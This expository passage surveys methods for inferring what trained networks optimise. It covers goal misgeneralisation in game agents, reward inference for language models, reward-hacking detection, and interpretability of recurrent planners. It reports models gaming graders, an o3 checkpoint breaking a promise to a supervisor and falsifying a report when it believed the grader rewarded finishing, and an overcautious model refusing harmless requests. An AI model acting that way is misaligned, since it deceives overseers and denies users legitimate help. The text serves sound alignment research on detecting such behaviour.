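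In all these tests, the "new recording" came from a network that the researchers had re-optimised themselves. The results show that a good reward leads to good predictions if the network adapts fully. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that real circuits may adapt only partly. They suggest checking whether the observed changes at least increase the objective under the new constraints.

### Networks with frozen weights

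An artificial network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the remaining units do not re-optimise when one is removed. A failed prediction of how they would respond if re-optimised would therefore be weak evidence about the network's function.

One test that still works is to put the frozen network in a situation where two candidate objectives imply different actions. The network's choice then counts against at least one of them. Some networks with memory can also be tested in new conditions because they adapt without any change in their weights. For example, the coin predictors that Mikulik and colleagues trained adjust their forecasts to each new coin. A third option is to resume training in the new condition to re-optimise the network. But further training can also change the objective, so this tests the network and its training together.

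### When the goal is known but the choice is not

Even an analyst who knows the right objective may not be able to predict what a frozen agent does. Bellot and colleagues considered an agent whose utility the analyst knows and can observe, and which always takes the best action according to its own model of the world. They asked what the analyst can infer from its past behaviour about its choices after the environment changes.

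The analysis assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. The agent is weakly predictable after a change if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, whichever model the agent has among those that fit the data. It is strongly predictable if the analyst can rule out all decisions but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It depends on the treatment and on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the analyst can tell apart. Then a second drug comes into use and sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table shows two models of what happens next.

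| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual Y, treatment 0 / 1 | Y with the drug, model A, treatment 0 / 1 | Y with the drug, model B, treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

Models A and B make all the same predictions when the drug is absent. When it is present, model A predicts that treatment 1 helps 80% of patients and treatment 0 helps 20%, while model B predicts that treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. Model A is correct, but the AI could have learned either model, so the analyst can't tell which treatment it will choose when the drug is present.

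Bellot and colleagues' first theorem says exactly when such a prediction is possible. Let the change set Z to z, and let c be whatever the agent observes before deciding. For each decision d, the original data give three numbers: $q_d$ is how often c occurs together with Z = z, $m_d$ is how often Z has some other value, and $y_d$ is the average outcome when c and Z = z occur together. The analyst can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

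$$\frac{y_d\,q_d}{q_d+m_d} > \frac{y_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}$$

The left-hand side is the worst result d could have in any model that fits the data, and the right-hand side is the best result d* could have. Patients who already had Z = z show what happens to people like them. For everyone else, we assume the worst about d and the best about d*.

The medical AI observes nothing about the patient before deciding, so both denominators equal 1. Patients with Z = 1 who do well on treatment 1 make up 0.4 of the population, so that is its worst case. For treatment 0 the corresponding share is 0.2, and the 0.6 of patients with Z = 0 might all do well once they take the drug, so its best case is 0.8. The difference is

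$$0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment. Treatment 1 may be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 2 by the AI's evaluation.

No set of outcomes could have settled the matter here, because only 40% of patients had Z = 1. With two treatments that don't affect Z, the inequality can hold only if more than half the cases already had the new value. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had Z = 1, and that among these patients treatment 1 helped 80% and treatment 0 helped 30%. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.72 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.37, so the analyst could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

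Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the original environment, by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the two bounds become −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also pursue a substitute for Y that it learned in training. If the substitute indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where Y does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how the substitute relates to Y, they fall to −1, and the data don't help. The same happens if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

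Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of objectives that fit its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when someone intervenes on the variables around them. If such an agent is always optimal, its choices reveal the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. The result requires the agent to perform well. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent performs too poorly in the real environment, an analyst can construct a false model of the world in which the same policy looks competent.

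### Trained agents that pursued the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of what they called goal misgeneralisation, where trained agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them for a different goal. Their agents had no memory, but the same kind of test applies to recurrent networks.

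In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had predicted the agent's behaviour during training, but only "go right" predicted its behaviour after the coin was moved.

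An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so this test needs a baseline too. For theirs, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

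The agent might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and helped to guide training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so an analyst who relied on them would have made the wrong prediction.

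Other agents learned other substitutes:

- An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

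The researchers also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to a small grid world. The probability of being an agent was above 99.9% for a policy that headed for its goal's old location, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. This comparison can help distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill.

An inferred goal can predict behaviour correctly in one test and fail in the next. The choice of the yellow gem suggested that the agent was following colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with over 1,000 trained agents. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect it through either colour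 channel. Agents that relied on the green channel would go for the green line, and those that relied on the red channel would go for the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Varied training makes an agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

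*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may produce an agent with a substitute goal even when a few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose a fraction α of training levels distinguish the two goals, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average score may therefore produce this agent.

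In experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the alternatives reached about 10% in two environments and about 1% in a third. Training that concentrated on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score generally needed fewer such levels. A high training score is therefore weak evidence about the goal unless the training levels often distinguished it from the alternatives.

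Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such predictions on 298 agents with frozen weights. Each agent had learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and some had then trained on a second object. The researchers ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object the agent reached first.

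They first inferred a score for each object, assuming that an agent chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining ones, leaving out near-ties. The training had never required consistent preferences between these objects, so this is good evidence that a simple objective describes the agents' choices, at least in these mazes.

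Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. Their model simulates how training on an object raises the value of its colour and shape, and of similar features. It predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. These figures include the agents used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same for agents left out of the fit. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. Its predictions diverged from their actual choices by 0.185 on average, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess. Ignoring the first stage raised the divergence to 0.264, because agents often continued to value features of their first goal.

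Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their results don't show how much the preferences would vary between training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

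## Inferring the objectives of language models

Most language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), then adds the selected token to the text. The growing text takes the place of a recurrent network's memory. Because each step depends on the model's own earlier output, researchers can still treat the model as an agent and try to infer its reward.

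### Text as a decision process

*Insights from the Inverse* describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, with no randomness. The policy π(a|s) is the model's probability for each next token, and the reward is a number that scores a piece of text, for example on how harmless it is.

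Inferring a language model's objective is easier than inferring that of a forager with private beliefs, because the analyst sees the whole state. But there are too many states to list a reward for each one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different replies of 20 tokens, so the analyst needs a formula or another network to represent the reward.

Restricting the reward to states made it unique in the earlier two-state example, but this doesn't work for text. Every text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so a reward for arriving at a state can include any amount of potential shaping. For instance, without discounting, a bonus of 1 for opening with an apology has no effect on behaviour if the model loses it at the next token, whatever that token is. Researchers usually avoid this problem by scoring whole responses.

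### Recovering a reward for harmless text

The experiments in *Insights from the Inverse* used two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model based on human judgements scores the outputs and training raises the score. Here the reward model was a toxicity classifier that gave higher scores to less toxic text. The researchers then tried to recover this known reward from what the models wrote.

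They used a max-margin method, which looks for a reward that separates good examples from bad ones as widely as possible. Each pair consists of a harmless output o⁺ from the trained model and a toxic output o⁻ from the earlier version. The inferred reward is

$$\hat R(o) = w^\top h(o) + b$$

where h(o) is the base model's hidden representation of the text, a list of numbers that the network computes while processing it. Only w and b change during the fit. With $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$, the basic version of the method minimises

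$$\mathcal L = \max(-x,\,-2x)$$

so ranking a pair the wrong way round costs twice as much as ranking it correctly by the same amount gains.

The test set contained 500 sentences, half of them labelled toxic. The paper reports that the inferred rewards matched these labels 84.15% of the time for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The error rates in its appendix imply lower figures, 74.6% and 84.6%, perhaps because they come from a different stage of the fitting.

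Agreement with the known reward was weaker. The larger model's inferred reward classified 72.0% of the test sentences the same way as the known reward. A failed fit that labelled every sentence harmless matched it on 64.2%.

That failed fit also implies that the known reward, which was used to train the model, classified 64.2% of the sentences as harmless. Only half were, so it missed at least 71 of the 250 toxic ones. A good copy of the known reward would reproduce those mistakes. The inferred reward matched the human labels more often than it matched the known reward, so it seems to be a general toxicity detector.

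A simple explanation is that the base model's representations probably already distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and the pairs contrast the two. Fitting w and b to such pairs could therefore produce a toxicity detector whatever reward the model had been trained on. Fitting w and b to toxic and harmless sentences that neither model generated would test this. If the resulting detector were just as accurate, the trained model's outputs would have contributed nothing.

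Some evidence suggests that they did contribute. When RLHF had barely reduced a model's toxicity, the inference also failed. The smaller model's inferred reward classified everything as harmless, and the larger model's identified only 18.4% of toxic sentences. The method can therefore give some indication of whether training changed toxicity, even if it can't identify the reward responsible.

The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train new models. The smaller model's toxicity ratio on one benchmark fell from 0.056 to 0.041 with the inferred reward and to 0.042 with the known reward. So the inferred reward is useful, but any reasonable toxicity classifier might have done as well.

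Many different rewards fitted about equally well. Of the 60 produced during one fit, the paper compares eight that classified sentences with similar success. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly favoured harmless text. The paper presents this variety as a strength, because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. Choosing a reward this way makes sense when training a new model, but it doesn't help identify what an existing model is optimising.

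### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the earlier model. If λ is the price of departing, the best policy for a prompt x and response y is

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Chalk and colleagues' soft-optimal policy, with the earlier model in place of the agent's usual mix of actions. Solving for the reward gives

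$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

A response therefore has a high reward if training made it much more likely.

Calculating Z would require adding up all possible responses. The method avoids this with a guessing task. For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and train a reward network to pick out the first. The probability that response i came from the trained model is proportional to $\pi_E(y_i \mid x)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x)$. Since Z is the same for all five responses, it cancels:

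$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)/\lambda}}$$

With λ = 1, a response that scores 2 against four that score 0 has a 65% chance of being the trained model's.

The method needs only samples of text. An analyst who could read both models' token probabilities could calculate the log ratio directly, without fitting anything. Either way, the analyst needs the earlier model, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial system. The reward is unique only up to a constant for each prompt, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the objective favours good answers to one question over good answers to another.

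Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The rank correlation between the inferred and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results contradict this.) In 84% to 88% of pairs of responses, both rewards scored the same response higher. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose these models' outputs over the original models' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

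This is better evidence than the toxicity result, because the inferred rewards closely matched several different training rewards. But the derivation assumes that training reached the best policy for its objective. If training strengthens some habit by accident, the formula will count that habit as rewarded.

IR³ is mainly meant to detect reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers apply a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a small number of active features, to the reward network rather than to the language model under study. This divides the inferred reward into a sum of contributions from the features. They then collect hacked responses and flag each feature whose average contribution to them is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

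In a model that wrote overlong answers, this method flagged 22 features, including ones for restating a point, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an overcautious model it flagged 19, including ones for standard refusals and hedging. Hacked responses got a higher hacking score than ordinary ones 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. A simple rule based on length reached 79% for overlong answers. In the overcautious model, further training that penalised the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

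The main weakness is that someone must supply roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to kinds of hacking that people already recognise.

### Inferring how a model weighs kindness against honesty

Both methods above return one reward at a time, although many may fit. A Bayesian method instead gives every candidate reward a probability:

$$p(R \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid R)\,p(R)$$

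If two rewards predict the data equally well, no amount of data changes the relative probabilities the analyst first gave them. The inference produces a range of rewards, and a wider range means more uncertainty. This range is easiest to calculate when the reward has few parameters.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a reward of this kind. They borrowed a model that cognitive scientists had developed to explain polite speech. In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The speaker privately gives it one to five stars, then chooses among eight descriptions, made up of four adjectives and their negations. The model gives each description u the utility

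$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb E[\text{stars} \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}}\log P(\phi \mid u)$$

The first term measures how well the listener can infer the speaker's true opinion s. The second is the number of stars the listener will think the cake got. The third concerns the speaker's image, and φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey, where 1 means purely informative and 0 purely kind. The speaker chooses descriptions with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, so α measures how strongly they prefer descriptions with higher U.

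In an example that ignores the third term, the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives it a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.4 stars. If the two weights add up to 1, the speaker favours "terrible" when the weight on information is above 0.55 and "not amazing" when it is below. We can therefore infer the weights from how often a speaker chooses each description.

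The researchers fitted the model to 2024 and 2025 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't, meaning they leaned more towards being informative. Allowing more reasoning made no further significant difference. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the weights in the expected directions, but more strongly than they do in people.

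Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the feedback, which shifted the weights but didn't make the two base models converge.

On held-out data, the fitted weights predicted choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline because they are not based on the model's behaviour. A comparison with a simpler rule, such as choosing the description that best fits the star rating, would be more informative.

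The weights also may not describe the language model's own objective. One version of the question asked what the speaker would be most likely to say. A model could answer this by predicting how polite people would be, and the weights would then describe its predictions about people. Murthy and colleagues also used versions that addressed the model as the speaker or as an assistant, but they generally averaged the results over all three. The method can also only divide weight among the three utilities in the equation, and they accept that these may not be the goals that best describe language models.

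### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do the task whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Behaviour in those cases can't show which objective the model has, just as behaviour on training levels with the coin always at the right-hand end couldn't show whether an agent was trying to get the coin or go right.

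Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If one copy of a model believes that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and another believes the opposite, any difference in their code shows how much the grader's preference affects their behaviour.

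The researchers trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that took the grader's preference for granted. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the models couldn't imitate a described response. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

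Early experiments changed beliefs about only one authority at a time and gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. The final method therefore always sets two authorities against each other:

1. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers a style and another authority, such as users, prefers the alternative.
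2. Train a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and record how often each uses the style. Call these rates $R_1$ and $R_2$.
4. Calculate the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better for the task.

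As in audits for planted objectives, the researchers first tried the method on models whose target they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users. That is plausible, but if so, these three tests don't confirm the method's accuracy for users.

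The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found none adequate.

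They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
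|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave similar results.

The method also picked out models that researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In the original gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader changed the rate of one coding style by 33 percentage points, averaged over three opposing authorities. In the version trained to cheat, the average change was 86 points. The same kind of training raised the change only from 2 points to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5.

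This method can reveal a goal that nobody asked the model to pursue, whereas capability-adjusted goal-directedness measures effort towards a goal stated in the prompt. But the analyst must already suspect that the model pursues the grader's approval. The result also doesn't show whether the model pursues that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The analyst doesn't need to read the weights, but does need permission to retrain the model, which outsiders may not have.

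It is unclear how general the o3 result is. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. This doesn't refute the original finding, since the two training runs presumably differed in many ways, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

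### Which strategies varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. More varied training may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simple mathematical model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

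A simple example shows why this could happen. If 1,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in only 100 episodes. With 100 environments, that number falls to 10. A model that works out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes either way.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in some training levels worked against the objective "go right", because going right no longer always reached the coin. The objective "do whatever the grader rewards" earns full reward wherever the coin is, so adding more environments can't penalise it unless the model misjudges what the grader rewards.

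## Comparing the result with what the weights and activations show

Researchers who can read a network's weights and activations can check an inferred objective against the computation that produces the behaviour. They have worked out much of this computation for a few small recurrent networks. It supported the inferred objective in some cases, but in others an apparent preference turned out to be a side effect of how the network works.

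### Finding where a recurrent network comes to rest

The state of a recurrent network keeps changing, so one way to understand the network is to find the states where the change stops. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a general method. They describe the network's state as a list x with one number per unit, which changes at a rate F(x). For a network with weights J between units, input weights B and input u, the rate for unit i is

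$$F_i(x) = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\tanh(x_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}u_k$$

The analysis has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and collect states that it passes through.
2. From each of these, search for a state that minimises $q(x) = \tfrac12|F(x)|^2$, which is half the squared speed. If q is zero, the state is a fixed point, where the network would stay for ever. If q is merely tiny, it is a slow point, where the network lingers.
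3. Close to each such point x*, replace the network with a linear approximation, $F(x^* + \delta) \approx F(x^*) + F'(x^*)\,\delta$, where F′ is the matrix of partial derivatives.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of that matrix. A small disturbance along an eigenvector dies away if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative, and grows if it is positive.

A fixed point where every disturbance dies away is an attractor, and can serve as a memory. At a saddle, disturbances die away in some directions and grow in others, as on a mountain pass with a valley on each side. The search in step 2 finds both attractors and saddles, whereas running the network forwards finds only attractors, because the state moves away from saddles.

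Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

Both rates of change are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. The system can therefore store one bit, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the two attractors' basins.

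They then trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As the researchers strengthened a pulse, it brought the state closer to a saddle, until the state crossed over and settled in a new memory. An observer could have listed the eight memories from the outputs, but the search also found the saddles, which explain how the network switches between them.

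A second network had to output the average of its last two input pulses. Storing two arbitrary numbers perfectly would require a plane of fixed points. The network instead had a plane of slow points, with only two true fixed points on it. The drift along the plane was negligible during a trial of about 30 seconds but became visible over 1,000 seconds. Someone who saw only ordinary trials could infer that the network remembers its last two inputs, which is true for the length of a trial but not for a much longer wait.

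The eight attractors of the first network also give a very short description of it as an automaton, a table of states and the inputs that lead from one to another. With eight states and six pulses, the table has 48 entries, of which 24 flip a bit and 24 change nothing. Researchers can extract an automaton from a recurrent network by grouping its internal states and recording which group follows each input. They can also look for a short program that reproduces the outputs. Either description specifies what the network computes but not its purpose, since the same 48 entries could keep track of three lamps or three locked doors.

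Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and leave open whether the method will help with harder ones. They also knew each task in advance, which made it easy to recognise eight attractors as eight memories.

### A network that behaved like a Bayesian observer

In *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) compared a network's behaviour with its internal dynamics on one task. A faint stimulus appears on the left or right, and the mouse (or network) has to report the side. Within a block of 20 to 100 trials, 80% of the stimuli appear on the same side. Then the favoured side switches without warning.

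An ideal observer keeps track of both the stimulus and the block. If it starts out undecided and learns that two stimuli in a row were on the right, its belief in a right-hand block rises to 80% and then to 94%. This belief helps it guess which side the next stimulus is on when the stimulus is too faint to see.

The researchers trained a network of 50 units and compared it with ideal observers that had the rules of the task built in. The network was almost as accurate and adapted about as fast after a switch, but it responded too quickly when the stimulus was faint and gave slightly too little weight to the block.

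Two dimensions accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's activity. One direction in this plane represented the network's estimate of the current stimulus, and another represented its estimate of the block. Each observation moved the state about five times as far along the first direction as along the second. Without input, the state could stay at any point along a line, which preserved the block estimate from one trial to the next.

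Schaeffer and colleagues then trained a network of just two units to imitate these dynamics. With s for the belief about the stimulus, b for the belief about the block, $o_R$ and $o_L$ for the two observations and f for feedback, it follows the equations

$$s' = \tanh(0.54\,s + 0.31\,b + 0.20\,o_R - 0.19\,o_L + 0.005\,f)$$

$$b' = \tanh(0.19\,s + 0.84\,b + 0.04\,o_R - 0.04\,o_L + 0.021\,f)$$

The two-unit network was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original. Another two-unit network, trained directly on the task, never learned to recognise blocks.

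Near s = b = 0 and without input, these equations have eigenvalues of 0.975 and 0.40. Time moves in steps here, so an eigenvalue of 1 would mean perfect memory. One combination of the two beliefs therefore takes about 27 steps to fade by half, while the other nearly vanishes within a few steps. The lasting combination contains some of s as well as b, which is how the memory of the block biases the next judgement.

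The equations also show a difference from the ideal observer that is hard to see in the behaviour. The ideal observer updates its belief about the block after each trial, using feedback to work out where the stimulus was. The network updates its beliefs about both the stimulus and the block at every step and almost ignores feedback. A single strong stimulus therefore shifts its belief about the block too far, although the errors average out over many trials. The weights also imply that false feedback would hardly affect the network, whereas an analyst who had seen only its near-optimal behaviour would probably expect false feedback to disrupt it.

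Fiete Lab's *Long overdue* (2021), a summary from the group behind the study, describes the solutions as "not Bayesian but rather simple linear filters over time". This is compatible with the behavioural result, because "ideal observer" is a good description of what the network achieves, while "filter" describes how it does so. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents does not rule out a similar difference between what a network achieves and how it achieves it.

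### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC plays the game well, although its designers gave it no model of what its moves do. It solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. This behaviour suggests planning, but complex rules of thumb could also produce it, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

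One of the network's habits seems to make no sense. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to positions on the board would have to treat this as an error or as a liking for walking. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, proposed that the network paces to gain time for computation. Most of their evidence was behavioural:

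- Pacing usually began within the first five steps of a level.
- Six steps of enforced waiting at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- Networks trained with a cheaper "wait" action waited more and walked in circles less.

The researchers also examined the network's activations using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from activations. The probes predicted, for each square, which way a box would next move from it. Together, these predictions formed a plan, which improved about 60% faster per step while the network was pacing than at comparable moments when it wasn't.

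A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also tried changing the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to erase the short route and start the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. On harder standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected boxes as intended about half the time. These edits often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box.

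In 2024 they found no sign that the network compares the values of competing plans, though they had low confidence in this negative result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described a mechanism for choosing between routes. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board. In many of these, activity on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in one particular direction. Certain weights extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases dead ends. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one wins.

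The researchers tested this account by clearing the memory of selected channels at each step. Clearing the 59 channels that held routes cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The main structures also appeared in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

The network usually takes the shortest path because a short route is normally complete sooner. Its route channels don't measure length. To show this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. An analyst who saw only the network's usual preference for short paths would naturally infer a penalty per step, which was part of the training reward.

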